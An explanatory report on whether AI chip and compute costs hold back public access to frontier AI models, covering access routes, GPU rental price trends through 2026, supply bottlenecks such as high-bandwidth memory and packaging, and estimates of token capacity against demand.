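# Do Hardware and Compute Prices Hold Back Public Access to Frontier AI?

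## What would it mean for compute to hold back access to frontier AI?

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems available at a given date. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the capability index in *Our latest work*, a running list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. Making and running such models takes compute, or computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. These chips are expensive, and according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the leaders of most major AI companies have publicly said they want more of them than they can get. Some ordinary people, small firms and poorer countries seem to go without the best AI because they cannot afford the chips or find any to buy, but this does not seem true of all of them. Telling the cases apart takes a few definitions.

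### Chips, models and tokens

An AI chip is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic that AI models require. Graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia make up about two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Alternatives include Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Nvidia's 2022 flagship, the H100, launched at $34,000, compared with $5,700 for its 2016 counterpart, but Epoch AI calculates that the H100 does seventeen times as much computation per dollar. The most expensive component is the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is fast memory in the same package as the processor. A model generally has to fit into HBM to run at a useful speed, so a large model needs several chips even if only one person is using it.

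An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets those numbers by running vast amounts of data through the system, and inference uses the finished model to answer requests. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) list compute, data, algorithms and human talent as the inputs to AI, and they point out how compute differs from data and algorithms. Anyone who gets hold of a dataset, an algorithm or a trained model can copy it while the original owner still has it, but a chip is a physical object, and its owner can keep everyone else from using it.

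Models read and write text in tokens, pieces that are often only part of a word. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains that the chips first process the whole question in parallel, then produce the answer one token at a time, reading the model's weights out of HBM again for each new token. Each reading serves every request in progress, so operators handle many users together. In Epoch AI's simplified calculation, the total output of a rack of 72 chips running a trillion-parameter model keeps rising until about 870 people share it. This sharing is much of the reason an answer can cost a few cents even though the machine that produces it costs more than a house.

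Some developers keep their weights private and sell hosted access, where customers use the model on the provider's machines through an app, a subscription or a paid programming interface (API). Others publish the weights. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, calls a model "open-weight" when third parties can download, run and adapt it. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) also requires the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. Neither definition amounts to open source in the strict sense. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe required by the standard definition of open-source AI. For access, though, the missing recipe matters less than the fact that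 anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model without going through its developer.

### Four routes to frontier-level capability

Publishing a model does not guarantee that people can use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, which makes a model available, from access, which also requires infrastructure, money and technical skill. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how large the gap between release and access can be.

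Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the download, lists the model at 2.8 trillion parameters and compares its scores with those of the leading closed models of the time. It was close to the frontier, though not level with it on every test. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, it scored 88.3, against 88.0 for Claude Fable 5 and 88.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it scored 43.5 without tools, well behind Fable 5's 53.3. The download is free, but Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that it is 1.56 terabytes, and a good home computer has only tens of gigabytes of memory. Mistral, a French company, also released the weights of a one-trillion-parameter model in October 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights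 for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

Someone who wants capability of this order has four ways to get it.

To **use a hosted model**, a person needs only an ordinary device and an account, not AI chips. Most popular models have a free tier with limited use, and OpenAI sells ChatGPT subscriptions at $20 and $200 a month. Programmers usually pay by the token. In Epoch AI's May 2026 price comparison, GPT-5.5 cost about $30 per million output tokens, so a typical 800-token answer cost less than three cents, excluding the charge for reading the question. Heavy use can cost much more. Epoch AI cites reports that some Apple software engineers may spend up to $300 a day on tokens.

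**People can rent chips and run an open-weight model on them.** *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind the widely used model-serving program vLLM, says that Kimi K3 "can barely fit" in a single server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and needs at least sixteen of the B200s, which have less memory. The cloud company Hyperstack ran the model for $64 an hour at its spot rate, a discount rate for capacity that a provider can typically take back at short notice. At that rate, an afternoon's experiment costs a few hundred dollars, and a service that stays up all month costs about $46,000, whether or not anyone uses it.

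Solaiman and colleagues calculated the cost of buying the chips to run DeepSeek v3, a leading open-weight model of early 2025. It needs eight Nvidia H200s at about $32,000 each, or $256,000 in total, not including servers, electricity, cooling and maintenance. Kimi K3 needs eight newer chips with more memory, which would probably cost more.

**Training a new model** at the frontier takes tens of thousands of chips or more. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the growth of training runs, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 24,000 chips in 2022 and that the frontier models trained in 2024 used around 100,000 H100s. At the H100's release price, 100,000 of them cost $3.4 billion, not including buildings and power lines. A single training run costs less than that, because developers can rent chips instead of buying them and a run uses the chips for only part of their life. But staying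 at the frontier takes many runs and experiments. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which presumably covers serving customers as well as training.

Frontier-level capability can therefore cost anything from nothing to billions of dollars, depending on the route. A claim that chips keep people away from it means little unless the speaker names the route.

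### When compute is the binding constraint

Economists call a constraint binding if loosening it, with everything else unchanged, would change the outcome. By that definition, compute holds back access to frontier AI if cheaper or more plentiful chips alone would let more people gain access, or gain it sooner. If they would not, compute may still be a large expense, but something else limits access.

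If AI chip prices halved, a household that wanted to run Kimi K3 on its own hardware would still need well over $100,000 and would still go without, though a university department with a research grant might be able to buy the server. So whether chip prices hold back access can depend on how far they fall and how close the buyer already was to affording the hardware. It also depends on the alternatives. The household can use Kimi K3 through Moonshot's website, but without a server it lacks a private copy that nobody can change or withdraw. Lacking that copy matters for some purposes, though much less than having no access to the capability.

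Compute can also get cheaper without becoming more plentiful. A start-up that can afford compute may find that every suitable cluster is already rented. In that case it needs more chips to be available, and a lower list price would only lengthen the queue. The condition that nothing else changes is also somewhat artificial, because a developer that receives extra chips may use them to train its next model and leave its limits on users unchanged. The test covers what more compute would do for users if some of it reached them. Whether it would reach them is a separate and important question.

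However cheap chips become, a developer may still decide not to release a frontier model, a law may restrict it, or the people who want it may lack the skills or organisation to use it.

### Higher prices, closed doors and delays

Scarce compute can lead to price rationing, in which the seller raises the price until demand falls to match supply. Epoch AI expects this for the largest models if demand for tokens keeps outpacing the capacity to produce them, with buyers who need tokens for coding and other valuable work outbidding casual users.

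Under quantity rationing, a provider keeps its price the same and limits use through caps, queues or refusals. Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 is a clear example. Within 48 hours, requests had pushed its computing cluster close to its limit, and the company suspended new consumer subscriptions to reserve all its capacity for existing subscribers, as TechNode (2026) reported. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 20)* (2026) adds that Moonshot planned to reopen subscriptions gradually as new computing power became available. Compute was limiting access, because Moonshot wanted to serve new customers who could pay, and more chips would have let it do so sooner. Someone looking only at the subscription price could have missed this shortage, which is a reason to treat stable prices as weak evidence that compute is plentiful.

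Publishing a model's weights can partly make up for a developer's shortage of chips. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports the argument that such a developer benefits because outside hosting companies can then serve the model on machines they have already paid for. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 eight days after the suspension.

The last symptom is delay. When providers steer everyday users towards smaller and cheaper models, those users get today's best capability later, once a small model has caught up, which Epoch AI expects to happen quickly. The access lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its becoming more widely available. In September 2026, Mozilla put the lag between closed and open-weight models at about four months. A lag is harder to interpret than a price or a queue because its length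 does not reveal its cause. Developers of open models may be four months behind because they have fewer chips, or because they learn from what the leaders have already done.

### Which public?

"The public" includes people and institutions that depend on compute in different ways. A person on a free tier doesn't pay for compute, but if it is short, they hit a message limit or get a weaker model until the provider adds capacity. A start-up that builds a product on a frontier model pays for every token its customers use, so prices affect it directly. If it wants to run its own copy of an open model, it competes with much larger firms for the same rented chips.

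Hosted access may be cheap for a university laboratory but still unsuitable for its research. Scientists who study how a model works need its weights and the full set of probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* describes a closed system as one that takes in text, processes it through a hidden procedure, and returns text. Such a laboratory therefore has to run a model itself, on chips it rents or owns. Solaiman and colleagues observe that compute is heavily concentrated in industry, and that an open-weight model that needs a lot of compute may be out of reach for many researchers.

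A government may have no way to run a frontier model on its own soil even if all its citizens can open a chatbot. Gomes argues that most countries can neither train nor host one. He cites a 2024 survey by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered GPUs. They sorted the world into a "Compute North" with chips fit for training, a "Compute South" with chips fit for inference, and a "Compute Desert" with neither. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which uses customs and production data, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. A government outside those two countries can buy hosted access, but it then sends its data to a foreign company and relies on that company and the company's government to keep the service running.

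## What does it cost to rent an AI chip, and how has that changed?

A start-up or laboratory that runs an open-weight model itself often rents chips by the GPU-hour (one chip for one hour). The price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from about $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, although most people in the business had expected older chips to keep getting cheaper. Rents for newer chips then rose much faster, until some fell in the autumn.

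Most published rents cover two generations of Nvidia chips. The H100 and H200 belong to the older generation, Hopper. They do similar work, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 usually has 80. The B200 and B300 belong to the newer generation, Blackwell, and have even more memory. The GB200 and GB300 are Blackwell chips that Nvidia combines with its own general-purpose processors, often in racks of 72.

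### A two-year fall and a rebound

Chips were scarce in 2023, and renting them without a long commitment was expensive. The *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip industry, puts the blended short-term and contract price of an H100 at $6.62 an hour in the second half of that year. Customers who signed for a year typically paid less than half that.

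| Period | Composite index, $ per H100-hour | One-year contracts, $ per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | 2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 4.77 | 2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.91 | 1.90–2.10 |
| July 2025 | 2.79 | 1.70–2.00 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | 2.00–2.70 |

The contract column shows the middle half of the prices in the firm's surveys, so a quarter of contracts cost less than the range shown and a quarter cost more. The commonly quoted figures of $1.70 and $2.35 are the midpoints for October 2025 and March 2026.

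Rents fell for two years because providers had chips to spare. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, they competed on price to keep their machines busy before the next generation arrived. By early 2026 the spare capacity was gone. On-demand chips, which customers can normally rent immediately, sold out in February. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, a small order for the industry, half the providers it asked had nothing left. Customers had already booked all the new capacity due to come online before August or September.

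A start-up looking for chips that March might therefore have found none to rent, even if it was willing to pay 40% more.

### Why a four-year-old chip became more expensive

Blackwell chips do the same work as Hopper chips at a much lower cost, so the market had expected Hopper rental prices to drop as Blackwell spread. Financial analysts criticised cloud companies for assuming in their accounts that a chip would stay useful for six years.

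This reasoning works only if customers can get the newer chip. If a Blackwell chip is available and does a job for half the money, nobody should pay full price to do it on an H100. In early 2026, though, the wait for new Blackwell deployments stretched into June and July. A customer who needed chips in March had to choose between an H100 and no chip, and would pay up to what the work was worth. SemiAnalysis estimated that AI tools could return five to ten times their cost, which would leave plenty of room for rents to rise before customers stopped renting.

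Several things had used up the spare chips. Demand for inference grew quickly in late 2025 as companies adopted open-weight models, and again with AI agents that work through long, multi-step tasks. Higher memory prices made servers more expensive, and some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters. The H100 was also still good value for some training work.

The large AI developers made the shortage worse for everyone else by keeping their old chips. Although they had new clusters on the way, they renewed their H100 and H200 contracts, so smaller customers couldn't rent those chips. Some H100 customers renewed at the same rate they had agreed to two or three years earlier, and some signed for four more years.

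SemiAnalysis helps AI developers find chips and sells price data, so it benefits from an active rental market. But other companies' price indexes also rose that spring, and the one for the B200 rose far more steeply than SemiAnalysis's H100 figures.

### Why the indexes disagree

The price of renting an H100 depends on the rental terms, which vary widely. On-demand customers pay by the hour and can stop when they like. Spot rates apply to capacity that the provider can withdraw, although index compilers also use "spot" loosely for any current short-term price. Contracts run from a few months to about three years. Offtake contracts are longer, usually five years, and commit the buyer to most or all of a new cluster.

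On-demand prices are a poor guide to scarcity. Providers tend to keep prices fixed for long periods while the share of chips in use rises and falls, so a sold-out provider can charge the same price as it did when half its machines were idle. This may be why the composite index in the table, which gives extra weight to the largest cloud companies (hyperscalers), hardly moved during the shortage between October 2025 and March 2026, while one-year contract prices rose by almost 40%.

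Advertised prices also differ from the prices customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October 2026 an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised on-demand rate was $3.53. The index covers neoclouds, newer firms that mainly rent out AI chips, and gives larger rentals more weight. The median comes from 36 listings by 34 providers, whether or not anyone had rented at those rates. EconoTimes warns against comparing the two directly, so the 79-cent gap is not simply a discount that customers can ask for. A small customer with little bargaining power probably pays closer to the advertised rate.

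Measures of the B200's rental price differ widely. In early March 2026 the index from Ornn, a company that tracks completed rentals, had the chip at $2.31 an hour, while SemiAnalysis found customers competing that spring to pay $14 for Amazon's spot B200s. The latest index figures, published in early December, both show large increases, but of different sizes. *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, a short item from the Chinese technology news outlet 钛媒体, reports that Silicon Data, another index company, calculated that B200 spot rents were 28% higher in November than in May. Ornn's late-November price was 48% above its highest price in May.

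The length of the commitment matters even more. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what data-centre companies earn per megawatt of capacity. CoreWeave, a large neocloud, disclosed about $40 million a year on contracts of three to six months, while five-year contracts at other companies brought in between $9.7 million and $18.7 million a year. Based on SemiAnalysis's cluster sizes, a megawatt runs roughly 480 GB300 chips, so the short contracts come to about $9.50 per GPU-hour and the five-year ones to $2.30 to $4.45. These conversions are rough, because the contracts cover different chips and companies count megawatts differently. Some of the five-year deals may also date from before rents rose. Even so, a company that can promise five years of payments seems to pay far less for compute than one that can plan only a few months ahead.

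Long contracts sometimes cost more than renting on demand. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that Silicon Data had found some businesses paying more than the on-demand rate for long contracts, because they expected the chip shortage to last and wanted to secure future supply.

### The climb through autumn 2026

Ornn's B200 price more than doubled in the spring, from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April. The premium for a B200 over an H200 widened from 28 cents to $1.80. The venture capitalist Tunguz noticed that the B200 price tended to jump around the release of major AI models. New models may have increased demand for the chips, but releases were frequent enough that some would have coincided with price rises anyway.

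The B200's rental price reached $6.11 on 30 May and then slipped. TechNews' *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (2026) reported in June that traders on the prediction market Kalshi doubted it would pass that price again. By 8 November it was about $9.95, more than four times the early March price.

The next table compares three sets of prices. The August figures are medians of posted on-demand rates from the research firm AIMultiple, which Akash Network, a marketplace for computing power, republished. Ornn's figures for late November come from *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), a stock-forum account's repost of an article by the Chinese news agency Cailianshe. The last column comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which does not name the index behind its figures.

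| Chip | Posted median, August ($) | Ornn, late November ($) | EconoTimes, 28 November ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3.38 | – | 2.95 |
| H200 | 4.47 | 6.53 | 6.88 |
| B200 | 6.22 | 9.07 | 9.52 |
| B300 | 7.98 | 10.87 | 10.85 |

Posted rates are usually higher than the prices customers pay, so the table probably understates how much the three more expensive chips rose after August. The H100's apparent fall probably comes from the change in measure, since its price in the index of completed rentals was $2.74 in mid-October.

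In late November, renting an H200 cost more than twice as much as renting an H100, a chip of the same generation. The most likely reason is the H200's larger memory, because demand for running large models had grown enormously. The H100's price was back within the range that customers on one-year contracts had paid in 2023, so old chips had not become cheap. But buyers who could manage with less memory avoided most of the increase.

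The more expensive chips matter most to someone who wants to run a frontier-level open model. At Ornn's late-November price, the eight B300s needed to run Kimi K3 cost about $87 an hour, roughly a third more than Hyperstack's rate of $64. A month of continuous use at Ornn's price would cost around $63,000. For customers of hosted models, by contrast, the price of tokens fell sharply over the year, as Phillips (2026) pointed out in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*.

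Rents rose less on longer contracts, an early sign that the increase might not last. In Silicon Data's comparison of November with May, B200 spot rents rose by 28%, twelve-month contract rents by 22% and 24-month contract rents by 14%. Customers were less willing to accept such a large increase for two years, perhaps because they expected supply to catch up.

### The turn in November

Ornn's B300 price had been falling since mid-October and was 24% below its peak by late November. By then, the H200 had fallen 16% and the B200 about 9% from their peaks earlier that month. Investors took more notice when SemiAnalysis told its clients in the last week of November that SpaceX had cut its rents.

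SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, also runs his AI business and has become one of the largest companies renting out AI chips. It had trouble connecting its Colossus 1 data centre to its other sites, partly because the chips did not match, and rented the site to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). SpaceX also cut its hourly price for Blackwell chips in small clusters from between $15 and $15.50 to between $10 and $12 (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). The new price was about what its big customers, Anthropic and Google, already paid, and it removed the premium that small customers had been paying because chips were scarce.

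SpaceX seems to have lowered its chip rents to catch up with a market that had been falling for weeks, although Parekh calls it the "first canary" of the decline. Ornn's B300 price had already dropped from about $14.30 to $10.87, close to the middle of SpaceX's new range.

The same note to clients reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on a cluster of about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX was offering them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% less than Ornn's current price. Earlier in the month, an Anthropic executive had told analysts that its agreement with SpaceX would not run past the middle of 2027. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商* (2026), Musk then claimed that Anthropic had told him it would very likely keep renting from SpaceX and wanted much more capacity. When the note cast doubt on this claim, he did not withdraw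 it, and added that Google also wanted to rent more.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a company can return old chips while renting more new ones. This cluster is also a small part of what Anthropic rents. At $5 per chip-hour it would bring in about $180 million a month, while Anthropic's full payments to SpaceX were due to reach $3.1 billion a month from December. The return of the H200s is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic needs less compute. The low asking price is better evidence about the market, because SpaceX evidently did not expect to get November's rents for H200s in 2027.

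Contract prices fell as well. SemiAnalysis found that rents for B300s and GB300s dropped by 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most of these contracts, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). SemiAnalysis pointed to new supply rather than weak demand. For most of 2026, long-term contracts had taken nearly all the new chips, and so few shorter contracts were signed that their prices were unreliable. Then several suppliers began offering capacity for 2027 at about the same time. A programme led by Nvidia was bringing more than 600 megawatts online, mostly for contracts of one to three years. SpaceX was building up to three gigawatts, and a new US rule on foreign customers left about 300 megawatts in need of new tenants. Buyers could now bargain over as many as 20,000 GB300s for delivery from February 2027.

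For start-ups and smaller AI laboratories, getting a contract at all may matter more than the 10%. A functioning market for one-year contracts lets them rent modern chips without committing to pay for five years.

Some chips also seemed to be going unrented. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. Another of its articles, *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, cited brokers who said that some AI start-ups had rented too many servers and were quietly trying to get out of their rental commitments. Subletting alone does not prove a glut, since SemiAnalysis had heard of renters doing it in the spring, when every chip was in demand. By November, however, some renters were subletting because they had overestimated their own needs.

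In the week to 28 November, rental prices rose by 4.7% for the B200, 14.7% for the H200 and 2.1% for the H100, according to EconoTimes. Only the B300 fell, and it was still well above its posted median for August, so the prices do not support talk of a collapse. The figures published in the first week of December covered November, so they could not show whether the fall had continued. They are consistent with a market in which the newest chips had become extremely expensive and were getting cheaper as buyers expected more supply.

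### Are there two markets?

Musk had a different explanation for the 10% fall. He argued that rents were still rising sharply for large clusters with fast, high-quality networks, and had fallen mainly for clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips whose users did not need such fast connections.

Such a split is technically plausible. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, so a slow network leaves them idle. Twenty small clusters therefore can't replace one large cluster for training a frontier model, but a company that serves a finished model can divide its customers among them.

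Musk has a financial interest here, since SpaceX earns billions of dollars from renting out large clusters. The evidence for his claim is mixed. SpaceX cut its price for small clusters, as he would predict, but the cut only brought them level with large ones. The 50,000 H200s are a large cluster offered at a discount, though an old one. Buyers were also bargaining over 20,000 GB300s, far more than his 5,000-chip threshold. The published figures from Ornn, Silicon Data and SemiAnalysis sort rents by chip and contract length but not by cluster size, so they don't show whether large clusters were getting more expensive.

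A chip's availability date may have explained as much of the difference in rents as the size of its cluster. 华尔街见闻 reports that Musk was publicly looking for GB300s to rent, so that SpaceX could run its Grok models on them and keep the unrented part of its Colossus 2 data centre for training. He would consider only chips that were already installed and running. Other buyers were meanwhile negotiating discounts on GB300s for February.

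## Why has the supply of computing power not kept up with demand?

For most of 2026, higher rents brought few extra chips to market, because the companies that make AI chips and their parts need years to expand. Their customers can raise spending much faster. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI*, published in April, compares the two groups' capital spending between 2024 and 2026. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together increased theirs by 190%, from $234 billion to $677 billion a year. The 50 or so largest makers of chips, chipmaking tools, servers, networking gear and cooling equipment increased theirs by only 45%, from $153 billion to $223 billion.

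Suppliers have good reason to be cautious, because they still have to pay for a new factory if the boom ends early. The comparison probably overstates the gap in real capacity, since buyers spent some of their extra money on buildings and higher prices. Suppliers can also increase output from their existing factories, though some have had more room to do so than others.

### From silicon wafer to working cluster

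TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for other firms, makes the processors for most leading AI chips. Memory companies supply the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC then mounts the processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring, a step called CoWoS packaging. Epoch AI estimates that the processor is ready about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging happens about eight weeks before. Adding factories takes much longer than getting a chip through existing ones.

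**Wafers** come mainly from TSMC, which has about 90% of the world's most advanced chip manufacturing capacity. Its most advanced factories were already running at full capacity in April, and its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that a new one takes two to three years to build. TSMC planned to spend about $55 billion on expansion in 2026, up 34% from 2025, but its capital spending had fallen from around half of sales in 2022 to a third.

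Even when factories are full, wafers may not be what limits the number of AI chips. Epoch AI calculates that the four largest designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used only about 12% of advanced wafer production for AI chips in 2025. The rest went into other products, such as phones and computers. If an AI chip company pays enough, TSMC can give it some of that capacity, and other customers then face the shortage.

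In **packaging and memory**, the same four designers could gain little by outbidding other buyers, because they already used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025.

Packaging caused the first major bottleneck, in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, but outside estimates suggest it grew almost fivefold, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Packaging capacity can evidently grow much faster than the supply of new wafer factories.

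The memory shortage has been harder to fix. Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make HBM at scale, and by April they had sold most of their 2026 supply. Epoch AI found that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging's share fell from 19% to 15%. Together, the early sales and the rising share make memory the most likely limit on chip production in 2026, although the share could also have risen because designers put more memory on each chip. In October, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) used expected HBM shipments to calculate how many chips the industry could make through 2027.

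The growth of AI agents makes the memory shortage worse. While a model works on a long task, it keeps intermediate results for all the text it has read so far, and these take up HBM alongside the model's weights. When HBM runs out, operators move some of this data to ordinary memory and solid-state drives, according to SemiAnalysis. Better software can help. Google's TurboQuant algorithm, for example, reduces the memory AI needs, and memory companies' shares fell briefly when Google announced it in March. But The Economist reported that HBM would probably stay scarce for years.

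Servers need general-purpose processors (CPUs) as well as AI chips such as GPUs. Morgan Stanley, an investment bank, estimates that AI agents need one CPU for every GPU, compared with one for every twelve GPUs in chatbot-style systems, because CPUs coordinate the agents' work. TSMC also makes many of the most advanced CPUs, so CPUs and AI chips compete for the same wafers.

Buyers can't avoid these limits by switching to another brand of AI chip, because Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips also need HBM and advanced packaging. Amazon had nearly sold out access to its Trainium2 chips by April, and customers had already reserved a significant share of Trainium4, due in 2027. Supply was still growing, however. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* records that Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026. Together, they had as much computing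 power as two million H100s, twice the previous quarter's total.

**Sites and electricity** were a smaller obstacle than chips in the spring, at least overall. Ivan Chiam of SemiAnalysis told The Economist that there were not enough chips to fill the data centres then under construction. But a data centre needs a site with a large power connection and permits, and many communities don't want one nearby. By one count, local opposition and lawsuits blocked or delayed $156 billion of American data-centre projects in 2025. Maine's legislature voted to ban data centres above 20 megawatts until November 2027. The governor vetoed the bill, but more than ten other states were considering similar measures. If chip production speeds up, the supply of sites with power could become the bigger constraint.

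### How many tokens could the world's chips produce?

In May 2026, Epoch AI tried to measure supply and demand in the same unit, tokens per second. It considered the 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s sold by the end of 2025, which together made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. It assumed they were all running Kimi K2.6, a one-trillion-parameter predecessor of Kimi K3, fast enough to give each user at least 35 tokens per second.

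For each type of request, the researchers calculated how long the chips would need to do the arithmetic and how long to move data in and out of memory, and used the longer time to estimate speed. They then adjusted the estimates to fit 111 real tests of a closely related model. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed but only 30% of their rated memory speed. This lowered the estimate for a GB200 rack handling short requests from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000.

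| Type of request | Input tokens | Output tokens | Combined capacity, output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| General use | 8,000 | 1,000 | 20 billion |
| Typical coding agent | 25,000 | 1,000 | 6 billion |
| Long coding session | 128,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 billion |

The same chips can produce forty times as many answers to short requests as to very long ones. A statement about "the world's AI capacity" therefore means little unless it includes the length of the requests.

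Demand was harder to measure. Exponential View, a technology newsletter, estimated that all providers together processed about 5 billion tokens per second, including 1.2 billion reported by Google. Both totals had grown about tenfold in a year. Epoch AI expected capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year if the model and request length stayed the same, so demand seemed to be growing about three times as fast as supply.

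The researchers also considered what would happen if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. At that level of use, engineers alone would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. Much of that range exceeds the 500 million per second that the chips could produce in long coding sessions. There could therefore already be too little capacity for agents, even if there is plenty for ordinary questions.

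Epoch AI acknowledges that these measures of demand are poor. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the growth came from small, cheap models and how much from large ones, or how much longer requests had become. Many providers also changed their prices during the period, which would have affected demand. The comparison also leaves out improvements in efficiency, which reduce the need for chips by letting small models replace large ones, but increase it by making large models useful for more tasks.

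The estimate understates the supply of compute available to users by leaving out the other 60% of the world's AI compute, and overstates it by counting every Blackwell chip as serving users, with none used for training or experiments.

### How long would a surplus last?

If the world could process 20 billion tokens per second on short requests and demand were 5 billion, capacity would be four times demand. If demand grows tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, that ratio shrinks by a factor of 10 ÷ 3.4, or about 2.9, each year. Capacity would be 1.4 times demand after twelve months, and demand would catch up after about 15. Counting from the end of 2025, the date of the chip figures, that would be the spring of 2027.

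The result depends heavily on the starting surplus. The 5 billion includes both input and output tokens, whereas the 20 billion includes only output tokens. If each output token came with eight input tokens, as in Epoch AI's general-use case, the surplus would be 36-fold and last about 40 months. The 15-month figure is better treated as an illustration than a forecast, showing how quickly spare capacity can run out when demand grows faster than supply.

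Even if the world's chips could in principle have answered every chatbot question several times over, start-ups looking to rent a cluster in early 2026 would have found no spare capacity. The leading models probably need more computing power than Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses, based on the two models' prices, that GPT-5.5 is significantly larger. Some chips sold in late 2025 would also not yet have been running, and AI developers needed many of the others for training.

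Providers would respond before they ran out of spare chips. They can raise prices, limit use or move customers to smaller models. Moving customers to smaller models is much less painful than it sounds, because the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes this fall as faster than for any other transformative technology in history.

### What the autumn figures change

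Epoch AI's later work suggests that capacity for agents is growing faster than the May estimate assumed. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Jason Li, 2026) introduced an index that rates chips on their memory and the links between them as well as on arithmetic speed. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that, by this measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw compute grew 2.6-fold. The difference makes sense because memory speed is the main limit on writing answers, and it has improved more in newer chips than a count of H100-equivalents would suggest.

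If supply grew 4.6-fold and demand grew tenfold, the fourfold surplus would last about 21 months instead of 15 before a shortage began.

The growth of demand matters even more, and tenfold may be too high. In their October article, Li and Bye put recent growth in leading AI developers' revenue at about fivefold a year. If token use grows tenfold and spending on tokens only fivefold, the average token is getting cheaper, and some of the extra use is a response to lower prices or a shift to smaller models. The right measure for Epoch AI's comparison is demand at a constant price and model size, which would then be growing more slowly than the token counts. Revenue is also a rough guide, since it leaves out free use and the Google searches that make up much of the token total.

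| Yearly growth in supply | Surplus gone if demand grows tenfold a year | Surplus gone if demand grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold (raw compute) | 12 months | 25 months |
| 3.4-fold (May estimate) | 15 months | 43 months |
| 4.6-fold (capacity for agents) | 21 months | More than 16 years |

With fivefold growth in demand and 4.6-fold growth in supply, supply nearly keeps pace. The evidence available in late 2026 can't rule out either extreme in the table, but it supports a shortage for the largest models and longest tasks much better than a lasting shortage of AI in general.

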